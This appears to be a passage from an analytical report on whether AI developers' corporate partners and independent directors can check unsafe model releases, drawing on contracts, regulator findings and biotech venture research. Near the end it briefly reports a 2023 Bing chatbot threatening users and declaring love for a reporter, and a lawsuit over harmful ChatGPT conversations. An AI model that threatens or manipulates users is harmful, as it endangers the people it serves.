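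A safety delay would affect Anthropic's credit from Google and Amazon differently because the two companies set different conditions. Google's remaining $10 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer the money if revenue falls short. Holding back a model could cost Anthropic some financing as well as sales, though Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past. Amazon's April agreement provided up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each available when the two companies reach a milestone for computing capacity. Postponing a model wouldn't by itself stop Amazon from building data centres. The revenue targets and capacity milestones are blacked out in the published contracts, so outsiders can't calculate how long a delay it would take to affect the money.

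The table covers the largest partners. A dash means that the tie is absent or that its size is unclear.

| Partner | Shares in Anthropic | Computing supply | Further finance on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Up to $15 billion under the April 2026 agreement |
| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Up to $10 billion |
| Microsoft | Committed $5 billion in 2025, bought more at the listing | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | — |
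| Broadcom | About $1 billion bought at the listing | Leases chips to Anthropic | Up to $42 billion, for chip rent only |
| AMD | $2.5 billion bought at the listing | Chips | Up to $2.5 billion, as Anthropic deploys its chips |
| Nvidia | Committed $10 billion in 2025, bought more at the listing | Chips, largely through cloud companies | — |
| SpaceXAI | — | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | — |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also distribute Claude and use it themselves. Anthropic describes Amazon's cloud business as its primary cloud provider and training partner. In the clearest case of shared staff, the two companies' engineers have worked together on Amazon's Trainium chips since at least 2024.

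These contracts also make Anthropic's partners somewhat dependent on it, though mostly the smaller ones. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that a year of Anthropic's commitments equals 39% of annual revenue at Akamai and Broadcom and 63% at SpaceX, compared with 4.1% at Alphabet, 2.1% at Microsoft and 1.5% at Amazon. Anthropic would struggle to replace Amazon, which could lose Anthropic's business without much trouble.

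### Why the totals for Anthropic's computing differ

Published totals of Anthropic's spending commitments range from $276 billion to $901 billion. Much of the confusion dates from October, when the prospectus described individual contracts but left the totals in its table of commitments blank. Reporters calculated their own totals and included different items.

The lowest figure, $276.2 billion, is the sum of the three cloud minimums. Kahn's figure of "at least" $389.9 billion adds SpaceXAI's $120.5 billion to the October minimums, which included $114.5 billion for Google. The SpaceXAI number is the maximum for a contract that Anthropic can leave in 2027, so "at least" is wrong for that part. Kahn's $475 billion also includes smaller cloud providers such as Nscale and Lambda.

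Kahn also gives a total of up to $750 billion including leased chips. Anthropic's rent for data centres it is setting up with partners is $125.2 billion, and it estimates its commitment to buy capacity on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031 at $125 billion to $150 billion. Adding the rent and the upper estimate to the $475 billion gives almost exactly Kahn's total.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds that estimate for Google's chips to a figure of $417 billion, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes the $417 billion as leases, so Forlini's total probably omits some of the purchases that Kahn counted. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute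 Deals in 11 Months* counts only recent deals.

Anthropic filled in its table in November with $895.4 billion, then revised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November. About half of that, an estimated $451.2 billion, is for leases that Anthropic had signed but that had not begun by the end of September, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Some of those leases depend on the landlord getting permits or finance. AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion for Anthropic because it leaves out data-centre leases to avoid counting the same capacity twice. It classes $441.7 billion of that as non-cancellable.

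The $900.9 billion is the best single figure for everything Anthropic has signed, but the table of commitments excludes the estimate for Google's chips, which would take the total past $1 trillion.

For a board considering a delay, the payment dates matter more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of that month, and it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together these would cover the year's commitments about three and a half times, before any revenue, although Anthropic also has other costs. A delay of a few months would be expensive, but the contracts alone would not make it unaffordable. The later commitments create more of the pressure, because Anthropic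 can pay them only if its revenue keeps growing fast.

### OpenAI's ties

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so any account of its ties has to rely on its suppliers' filings and on announcements. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in OpenAI computing contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, and $42.4 billion with two smaller suppliers, CoreWeave and Cerebras. The remaining $138 billion must be with Amazon, because AIStockWire lists $248 billion in Amazon contracts for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and $110 billion of that is Anthropic's. The documents don't state whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its total.

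Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the oldest and involves the most kinds of ties. Microsoft held about 27% of the company after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, though later funding rounds have changed the ownership. It also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including those payments. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year, which is in effect a loan from its supplier. A Microsoft executive attended OpenAI's board as an observer for some months, until July 2024.

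Microsoft depends on OpenAI much more than on Anthropic. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the September 2026 quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis that attributes around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. A long pause at OpenAI would therefore hurt Microsoft too, so Microsoft has reason both to press for releases and to fear a scandal.

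OpenAI's other partners overlap with Anthropic's. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, much of it conditional, and $30 billion from Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses through several clouds. Broadcom is designing custom chips with OpenAI, which Tom's Hardware notes makes Broadcom a supplier to two of the three largest American developers. Suppliers usually invest in developers, but OpenAI may end up owning part of AMD, which in October 2025 gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it installs AMD's chips.

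### What the biotech measure would record

The study's measure of shared history, applied strictly, would exclude nearly all of this. Hu and Oraiopoulos looked at the investors in a start-up's first round. Anthropic's first round was in 2021, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Amazon and Google invested later, so the measure wouldn't include them.

A looser version could treat the current strategic investors, such as Google, Amazon and Broadcom, as the syndicate. Those three companies form three pairs. Google and Amazon both joined a 2023 funding round for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If that was their only earlier deal together, and neither had ever invested alongside Broadcom, the average would be one-third of a tie per pair. Without the Hugging Face deal, the average would be zero, even though Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon at least $231.3 billion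 combined.

The measure can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Microsoft and Nvidia had both backed Inflection, Wayve and OpenAI before they invested in Anthropic, so that pair scores at least 3. But Microsoft's contract has the smallest minimum of the three cloud contracts. The measure would therefore make Anthropic look closer to the partners it could more easily do without.

Expertise similarity is no easier to apply, because the score depends on how one defines the fields. If the seven companies that bought shares at the listing all count as technology companies, they score 1, the maximum. If Google and Microsoft count as cloud companies and the other five as chip companies, the score is (2/7)² + (5/7)², or about 0.59.

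Uzzi's measure of how concentrated a firm's business is suits a developer better. The minimums in Anthropic's three cloud contracts give it a score of about 0.38, which falls to 0.28 if SpaceXAI's maximum is counted as a fourth contract. OpenAI's contracts give a score of about 0.32. Both developers would look somewhat less concentrated than the earlier example of a contractor with three manufacturers, who scored 0.42. These scores are rough because the contracts run for different periods and mix minimums with maximums. They also can't show whether either developer is over-embedded, because Uzzi's threshold was based on whether dressmakers stayed in business.

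### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities have studied dependence more directly than the venture-capital literature has, and with access to confidential contracts. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The report found that the cloud companies had significant equity in the developers and some revenue-sharing rights. They also had, to varying degrees, rights to consultation, some control, or exclusivity. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

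The FTC staff identified three issues to watch but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The partnerships could make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers, for both technical and contractual reasons. They could affect other companies' access to computing and engineers. They could also give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that nobody else had.

In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered only whether any of these partnerships amounted to a merger that it could review. The lowest level of control that British law recognises is "material influence" over a company's policy. The CMA decided in November 2024 that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It had closed its review of Amazon and Anthropic two months earlier because Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined share of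 supply were too small to qualify for review.

OpenAI was the harder case. In March 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to control its policy in practice. The CMA considered OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing, which had recently declined. It warned that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no concerns.

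These findings support the idea that a partner can gain influence through supply as well as votes. They don't show that any partner has influenced a safety decision, and neither authority set out to investigate that. The findings are also old for this industry. When the CMA decided on Google, Anthropic had none of the minimum commitments in the table above, and OpenAI had not yet signed its large contracts with Oracle and Amazon.

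### How the two kinds of partnership differ

The funds in a biotech syndicate are tied to one another by past and future deals. Alder and Birch, two of the funds behind the heart-drug company in the first section, have done six earlier deals together, and each will want the other's help with the next one. A Birch partner who embarrasses Alder at a board meeting puts that relationship at risk.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have much less reason to avoid disagreeing with one another, because they compete for the same cloud customers. They also compete with Anthropic. Forlini quotes an acknowledgment in the prospectus that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about Anthropic in their own strategy. This rivalry makes groupthink unlikely, but it doesn't produce much debate about whether Anthropic should release a model, because the companies don't meet as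 a group to decide that.

Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom all have large interests in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If one developer paused for safety reasons and its customers moved to the other, a shared partner might lose little. That could make it more tolerant of a pause than a supplier with a single large customer would be. Because the two developers share these partners, their suppliers are not independent sources of advice.

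An AI developer has far fewer alternative partners than a drug start-up. A start-up that falls out with a fund can approach dozens of others, although new investors will wonder why the old one left. Few companies can supply computing at the scale that Anthropic and OpenAI need, and most of those that can are already their suppliers. Anthropic has tried to reduce its dependence on any one supplier by running its models on chips from four makers and arranging its own data centres. This gives it more bargaining power than a developer with a single supplier, but the new data centres also commit it to long leases.

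The two kinds of ties last for similar periods. Venture funds usually run for about ten years, and the three cloud contracts last between about seven and ten, though some of Anthropic's other commitments continue to 2045. The larger difference is that the biotech measure is based on past deals. Six of them may leave Alder and Birch with trust and a sense of obligation, but neither has to join a seventh. Anthropic's contracts oblige it to pay for years to come, even if it doesn't trust the supplier.

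The biggest difference is the definition of success. The study counts a public listing as a success, so Anthropic would qualify from 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading, even if it had released a dangerous model the week before. OpenAI, which is still private, would count as not having exited. A developer that postponed its listing to fix a safety problem would do worse in the data than one that ignored the problem and listed on time.

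In biotech, regulators limit the damage from this mismatch between exits and safety, because a company can't sell a drug until an agency has reviewed the evidence that it is safe. An AI developer mostly decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release.

### What might still carry over

The best argument for applying the biotech research to AI is that the research's explanation doesn't depend on anything specific to drug development. Uzzi described partners who relied on one another for information and stopped looking elsewhere. A developer that trains its models on a partner's chips, sells through the partner's marketplace and shares engineers with it will learn much of what it knows about the industry from that partner. The FTC's findings on sensitive information suggest these partnerships do have channels for passing information, although the staff were concerned with what the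 cloud companies learn from the developers rather than the reverse.

But Uzzi's mechanism requires trust as well as dependence. The dressmakers he studied forgave a bad batch of fabric and warned their friends about a move to Asia. Anthropic's contracts have minimum payments and penalty interest, and the company warns investors in its prospectus about its partners' motives. These contracts look more like the arm's-length dealings that Uzzi contrasted with close relationships, though much larger. A developer in this position may know about a hazard but feel unable to act on it because its partners would prefer to ignore it.

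Biotech and AI are more clearly alike in their technical uncertainty. An odd result in a safety test of an AI model can be as ambiguous as the liver readings in the heart-drug trial, and people who want the model released will be inclined to read it favourably. But this would happen with any board under commercial pressure, including one whose members had never met. That is a reason for outside review, but it doesn't show that earlier ties make the board's judgement worse.

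The closest match between biotech syndicates and AI partnerships may be the small number of experts. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and many of them have worked at the same few companies. Gompers and colleagues found that companies did worse when two of their investors had once shared an employer, and they attributed most of the harm to poor decisions after the investment. If the people who judge safety at a developer, at its partners and among its evaluators are former colleagues, they might likewise miss the same dangers. This is still an analogy, because Gompers and colleagues also counted stock-market listings as success.

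It is therefore reasonable to ask whether an AI developer's directors and partners all get their information from the same few people. But the study doesn't justify applying its turning point to AI developers, or its estimate of how much a corporate investor or an independent director helps. A more relevant biotech study could check whether start-ups with more independent boards paused risky trials before a regulator made them do so. This is possible because regulators sometimes order a company to stop a trial on safety grounds, and listed companies often disclose these orders.

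## Judging whether a corporate investor can act as a check

A corporate investor can correct a closed group of investors if it knows something they don't, wants them to act on it and can make them listen. Studies of drug makers' venture arms support the first condition but are less encouraging about the second, and none measures safety. Microsoft, Amazon and Google know a great deal about AI, but they earn money when their partners release new models. Only Microsoft is publicly known to have had a formal part in reviewing a developer's releases, and it bypassed that review at least once.

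### What a drug maker's venture arm can add

Suppose that Cedar, the third investor in the heart-drug company, is the venture arm of a large drug maker, and that its observer hears about the abnormal liver readings at a board meeting. The observer asks the parent company's toxicologists about the readings, and they recognise the pattern as dangerous. They have data on failed drugs that no venture fund has seen, because companies publish little about the drugs they abandon. Cedar can accept a year's delay more easily than Alder, whose fund has to return its investors' money on a schedule. Cedar has also done fewer deals with the other two investors than they have done with each other, so it risks less by contradicting them.

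*Are Entrepreneurial Venture's Innovation Rates Sensitive to Investor Complementary Assets?* (Alvarez-Garrido and Dushnitsky, 2021) provides the best evidence that such help is real. It compares corporate and independent investors' results among 545 American biotech companies founded between 1990 and 2003. Companies with a corporate investor produced more innovation, and the advantage depended on how easily they could use the corporation's resources.

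Dushnitsky told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that 28% of laggard start-ups with a corporate investor had become leaders within four years of the investment, compared with 14% of those with independent investors. The researchers called a start-up a laggard if it was below the median for its age in both patents and scientific papers.

Drug makers also chose companies that were already more innovative, as Dushnitsky acknowledged. Comparing laggards with laggards removes only part of that difference, because a drug maker's scientists may be good at spotting a laggard that is about to improve. Dushnitsky offered two explanations for the effect beyond selection: access to the corporation's laboratories and knowledge, and its experience with clinical trials and compliance. That experience matters less in AI, where a developer can usually release a model without a regulator's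 approval.

Start-ups do not automatically get access to a corporate investor's experts. In *The Inside Track*, Balachandran studied 327 pairings of a drug maker with a life-science start-up it first invested in between 2001 and 2011. The venture arm's staff are often the only people at the drug maker with a financial reason to help, but the experts work in other parts of the company. One founder complained that there was "always somebody to say no". A venture manager described making a single introduction and leaving the start-up to do the rest.

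Balachandran compared similar start-ups backed by the same drug maker and counted how often their later patents cited the investor's patents, a common sign that knowledge has passed between companies. Start-ups with an executive who had worked at another large drug company made about four more of these citations than start-ups without one. The increase was about seven if the executive had worked at the investor itself, but only 8% of the pairings were of this kind.

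A corporate investor's knowledge passed best through people who had once worked there, but Gompers and colleagues linked ties such as a shared employer to worse results among venture capitalists. The investor that passes on the most knowledge may therefore be the one whose staff think most like the founders, which would make it less valuable as an outsider. Balachandran also cites a less favourable 2015 study by Pahnke, Katila and Eisenhardt, in which having a corporate investor either made no significant difference to innovation or reduced it.

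The results for exits are worse than those for patents. *The impact of corporate venture capital involvement in syndicates* (Kang, 2018) followed 1,121 American start-ups that received money from both corporate and independent investors between 2001 and 2013. The stronger the corporate investor's reputation relative to its co-investors', the less likely the start-up was to be sold or go public. The disadvantage was greater if the corporate investor was near the start-up, and smaller if it had worked with the independent investors before.

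Hu and Oraiopoulos want a corporate investor to bring dissent into a group whose members know one another too well. That remedy is hard to reconcile with Kang's finding that an influential corporate investor did less harm when it already knew the group. Kang's explanation is that corporate investors have aims other than an exit. Fewer exits therefore needn't mean worse companies, and a partner in less of a hurry to sell could be good for safety. But a corporation might equally want to keep the technology for itself.

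### Why start-ups are wary of corporate investors

*Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) studied corporate investment in five American technology industries over 25 years. Established companies that invest in a start-up might take its ideas. Start-ups accepted their money mainly when they needed something few others could provide, such as manufacturing or a large amount of capital, and when they could protect themselves. The defences that worked were keeping the technology secret and waiting until it was harder to copy.

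Park, LiPuma and Park (2019), in *Concentrating Too Hard?*, describe a paradox in which a start-up has to reveal details of its technology to get a corporation's money, but the corporation can then exploit the technology for its own benefit. In their study of 1,137 financing rounds of American technology companies, rounds with a corporate investor were less concentrated, meaning the money was spread more evenly or among more investors. They suggest that investors judge one another as well as the start-up, and limit their exposure to partners whose goals may clash with theirs.

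Ideas can also leak to a competitor through an investor that backs both companies. In *Exposed* (2015), Pahnke, McDonald, Wang and Hallen studied 22 years of venture investments in companies that made devices for minimally invasive surgery, and found that start-ups linked to a competitor through a shared investor went on to innovate less. They did not observe the leaks themselves, but the effect varied with the investor's opportunity and motive to pass on information.

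AI developers have investors of this kind. Besides its stake in Anthropic, Amazon owns roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Amazon could pass secrets between the two developers, but the greater danger for safety is that both have reason to keep secrets from Amazon. Safety tests reveal what a model can do, so a developer protects its business by withholding the results from an investor that also owns part of a competitor. Without those results, the investor lacks the information it would need to notice a hazard.

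### Four tests for a corporate investor

These studies suggest four things to ask about any corporate investor that someone proposes as a safeguard:

- Voice: does it have a vote, or at least a right to see safety information before a release?
- Skill: does it employ people who can judge whether a model is dangerous, and do those people see the information?
- Motive: would it gain or lose if the developer waited?
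- Freedom to leave: could it withdraw its money, computers or sales channels, and would that slow an unsafe release?

An investor needs to do reasonably well on all four, because a skilled investor without information can't identify the hazard, and an informed one that profits from the release may keep quiet about it.

### Microsoft at OpenAI

In November 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. Within three days Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had offered Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, which made the threat much less risky for them.

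Microsoft thus helped to get Altman reinstated without having a vote. Nadella also said that week that Microsoft had the rights, people and computing power to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. An investor's objections are normally credible because it is free to leave, but here that freedom worked against the board. If an investor can take the staff and technology with it, a project that the board halts may simply continue at the investor.

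Microsoft's conduct shows how much power a partner can have over a board, but not that Microsoft opposed safety. The board had not blocked a particular model, and Microsoft had received no warning and had customers who depended on OpenAI's products. The episode also does not show how Microsoft would respond if the board stopped a release because of a dangerous test result.

Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's new board in July 2024, saying the board had made good progress and the role was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining the partnership at the time. Apple, which was reportedly about to get a similar seat, did not take it. There is no public record of the observer raising a safety concern, though such comments would normally be confidential.

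American law restricts when a competitor can have more than an observer's seat on a company's board. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a competition law from 1914, forbids the same person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions when their competing sales are small. Enforcers also apply it when one company sends different people to the boards of two competitors. The statute doesn't mention observers, but in January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department argued in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that companies should not be able to use observers to avoid the ban. Microsoft had named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report three weeks after giving up its observer seat on OpenAI's board.

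The companies best able to judge a frontier model are mostly those building rival models, and Section 8 of the Clayton Act is meant to keep rivals off each other's boards. The law therefore makes it hard for one investor to have both a board seat and the expertise to judge the developer's models. The rule has a good purpose, since a director on both boards could help the companies fix prices or divide up customers. But anyone who wants an investor's scientist as a safety director would have to find an investor that doesn't compete with the developer.

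Microsoft still cannot appoint directors. Only the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board, although its stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). Microsoft's influence comes from contracts. OpenAI could restructure in October 2025 only after renegotiating its agreement with Microsoft, and it said when announcing the restructuring that Microsoft supported the board's plan (OpenAI, 2025).

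Under the new agreement, OpenAI's board also gave up a check on Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Under the old agreement, the board could declare that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft would then have lost its rights to the newest technology. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reports that the decision passed to a panel of experts that the two companies set up together. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, reports that Microsoft also kept its access until 2032, including to AGI models.

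Microsoft clearly has more AI expertise than it did in 2023. The October agreement allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other companies (Windows Central, *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI*). By June 2026 it was building its own frontier models, according to Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026). Its licence also gives it OpenAI's models to study. These changes make Microsoft a better judge of OpenAI's models but also a more direct competitor.

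The companies changed the agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's products still appear first on Microsoft's Azure cloud, unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to. Before the change, Microsoft might have slowed some releases by refusing to host them. Now OpenAI could take a model to Amazon or another provider, so a refusal on safety grounds would have much less effect. The announcement does not give Microsoft any role in safety decisions.

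The April terms may have made Microsoft slightly more patient about delays. OpenAI will keep paying it a share of revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total. If OpenAI is on track to reach that cap well before 2030, delaying a model by three months would only postpone some of the payments to Microsoft. Otherwise, Microsoft would permanently lose its share of the missed sales. In either case, Microsoft would also lose cloud revenue during the delay, and its stake in OpenAI might fall in value.

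### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon and Google have less voice than Microsoft. Their shares are all Class N, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as having no votes except where the law requires them. Delaware law requires a class vote on, for example, a charter change that would harm the rights attached to the class's shares, but not on whether to release a model. Even ordinary votes wouldn't help them much, because a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors.

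Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon were unhappy with Anthropic's approach to safety, it could not vote against the board, but it could sell its shares to a buyer who could vote against it. The founders' majority would limit what that buyer could achieve.

Shareholders without votes still have some legal rights. Delaware lets them ask to inspect certain company records, such as board minutes, if they have a proper purpose. Owners of enough shares in a public benefit corporation can also sue if directors fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose. For a listed company, the threshold is the lesser of 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, so Amazon and Google easily qualify, as would many wealthy individuals. But courts give wide discretion to directors who are informed and have no conflict of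 interest, and a lawsuit is too slow to stop a release planned for next week.

The information that Anthropic's partners are known to receive is mostly commercial and would not show Amazon that a model had behaved strangely in a safety test. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that the prospectus warns that cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms on their marketplaces. Anthropic also published an investors' rights agreement among the 33 exhibits that Rijo catalogued. Such agreements usually cover financial reports and the right to sell shares, and the reporting rights normally end when a company lists.

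Google has the skill to judge Anthropic's models, since its Gemini models compete directly with Claude and it employs many safety researchers. Amazon has its own Nova models. But Anthropic's directors would have reason to doubt a competitor's warning. If Google said that a new Claude model was too dangerous to release, it might be right, but it would also gain customers for Gemini while Anthropic waited. The directors could test the claim only by showing Google more of the model, which a company would avoid if it worried that an investor might take its technology.

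Both investors have mixed motives. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships when she led the agency, said in the week of Anthropic's listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon recorded $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. Now that Anthropic is listed, changes in its share price will affect its investors' reported profits every quarter. A 10% fall would reduce the value of Amazon's existing shares by about $16 billion. Amazon also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.6%.

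Amazon and Google have the most freedom to act in their role as distributors. Either company could decline to offer a new Claude model on its marketplace until it had seen the safety results. Cloud marketplaces together brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). A joint refusal would therefore do Anthropic serious financial harm, but competitors that agree on what not to sell risk breaking competition law. A refusal by one company would cost Anthropic less, because customers could buy the model from another cloud or from Anthropic itself.

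### An outsider in biotech but an insider in AI

The case for a corporate investor in biotech depends on the investor joining the group from outside. Cedar isn't the start-up's landlord or its main sales channel, so the start-up can ignore or dispute its advice without risking the whole business.

An AI developer's corporate investor is often its closest partner. PitchBook (2026) notes that Anthropic's funding and sales would both suffer if either Amazon or Google pulled back. This dependence gives the two companies influence that Cedar lacks, but it also gives Anthropic's managers a strong reason to avoid disappointing them, which is the pressure that a safety check is supposed to resist. Bringing in another large cloud company as an investor would reduce Anthropic's dependence on the existing ones but add another partner that benefits from quick releases.

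In most of the biotech research, the corporation is one of several investors in a syndicate, and the independent funds can restrain it. Kang concluded that corporate investors help start-ups to exit as long as reputable independent investors are also present. At Anthropic, the independent investors are spread across a public market and have fewer votes than the founders, so they could not easily restrain Amazon if it used its contracts to push for a release.

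A closer match for Cedar might be an insurer or a bank that uses AI models in its own business, has a small stake and sells the developer nothing important. It would see failures in its own systems and lose money from them. But a small shareholder has little influence over a company that Lichtenberg values at $1.5 trillion. The potential corporate investors with enough influence are mostly those with the most to gain from a release.

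### Whether liability and reputation make partners careful

A defender of corporate investors can reply that a large partner has more to lose from a disaster than a venture fund does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models to hospitals, banks and governments under their own names. A serious accident could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and destroy much of the value of their shares in the developer. On this view, self-interest should make these companies cautious even if they don't care about the public.

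The argument is sound only up to a point, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a pause would reduce the value of Amazon's Anthropic shares by 5%, or about $8 billion, and a serious accident would halve it, a loss of about $80 billion. Amazon would benefit from the pause only if it lowered the chance of an accident by more than ten percentage points (8/80). If the accident would also do $1 trillion of harm to other people, a decision-maker who counted that harm would want the pause if it lowered the chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points (8/1,080). A pause that lowered the chance by an amount between those two figures would be in the public's interest but not in Amazon's.

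Liability narrows the gap if it makes the partner pay for some of the harm to others. As shareholders, Amazon and Google can normally lose only the value of their shares, but a company that sells a product or helps to approve it may be liable in its own right. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son, who had had long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release of a 2024 model despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short.

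If such claims succeed, partners might read test results more carefully. But they might also refuse any role in approving releases to limit their legal risk, because a company that never saw the results is harder to blame. Lawmakers could avoid this by making distributors responsible for checking what they sell, even if their contracts give them no right to see the developer's tests.

The lawsuit refers to the arrangement that came closest to making a corporate investor a formal safety check. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before either company released them. Microsoft had the skill to assess the models and a seat on the board. In 2024 a former OpenAI employee told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed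 that a small test had included the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

Microsoft's launch of a Bing chatbot in February 2023 also partly supports the argument from reputation. The chatbot, which used an early version of GPT-4, threatened some users and declared its love for a reporter. Within about ten days, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, though it soon began to relax the limit. Embarrassment made Microsoft more careful, but only after the release. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against moving so quickly, so here the developer was more cautious than its investor.

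There seems to be no public case of Microsoft, Amazon or Google asking a developer to delay a model on safety grounds. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, since an investor would probably ask in private and both sides would have reason not to disclose the request. But it leaves outsiders with no record for judging whether these companies would press for caution.

General Motors (GM) is a better example of an investor imposing caution. It owned more than 80% of Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, GM's top lawyer took a senior role there, and Cruise's chief executive resigned. GM stopped funding the taxi business a year later. GM had the votes to force changes, and its own reputation and money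 were at stake. Even so, Cruise halted the service only after California had suspended its permits and accused it of withholding video of the accident.

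## Judging whether directors are independent and able to act

An independent director usually has less to gain from a release than Amazon or Microsoft does. But research on company boards gives little reason to expect much from independence as companies normally define it. More depends on who chose the director, what the director can find out, and whether a decision to stop would last. OpenAI's safety committee has an explicit power to halt a model, though there seems to be no public case of it doing so. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of seven directors, but for most of 2026 it had at most three in place. A board committee and the employees also have a say over one of the four seats.

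### Why start-ups appoint independent directors

The heart-drug company's board of two founders, two investors and a cardiologist is a common arrangement. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, tracked board membership at 7,780 venture-backed start-ups between 2002 and 2017. After the second round of funding, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director.

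Control of the board usually passed from the founders to the investors. Founders and other executives controlled 47% of boards at the first funding round, and investors controlled 62% by the fourth. In between, there was often a stage when neither side had a majority and an independent director held the deciding vote, a role that Ewens and Malenko call mediation. Each side worries that the other will abuse a majority, for example by dismissing the founder or forcing a sale, so both accept an outsider who can settle disputes. Start-ups were 19% more likely to have such a director at the first round if their investors included a fund with a record of replacing chief executives.

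Founders and investors often disagree about a sale or a dismissal, but both usually want the product released. A director who mediates between them can't do much about a danger that both would rather ignore.

Start-ups were also less likely to have a tie-breaking independent director if one of their investors had backed the same founder before. Ewens and Malenko suggest that people who choose to work together again tend to share views and have less need for a mediator. If shared views are the danger, as Hu and Oraiopoulos argue, start-ups tend to leave out independent directors where they would be most useful. This pattern also means that a company with both close ties and an independent board is unusual, and may differ from others in ways the biotech study didn't measure.

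Ewens and Malenko report that commercial databases often omit or misclassify executives and independent directors. Their own records differed from one such database on who controlled the board in 49% of cases. The online profiles that Hu and Oraiopoulos used probably have similar gaps, which is another reason for caution about their study. Their average of 17% independent directors is close to the 18% implied by Ewens and Malenko's figures (0.8 of 4.5 seats), so the average looks right, but Hu and Oraiopoulos could still have misjudged many individual boards.

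### What independence predicts at larger companies

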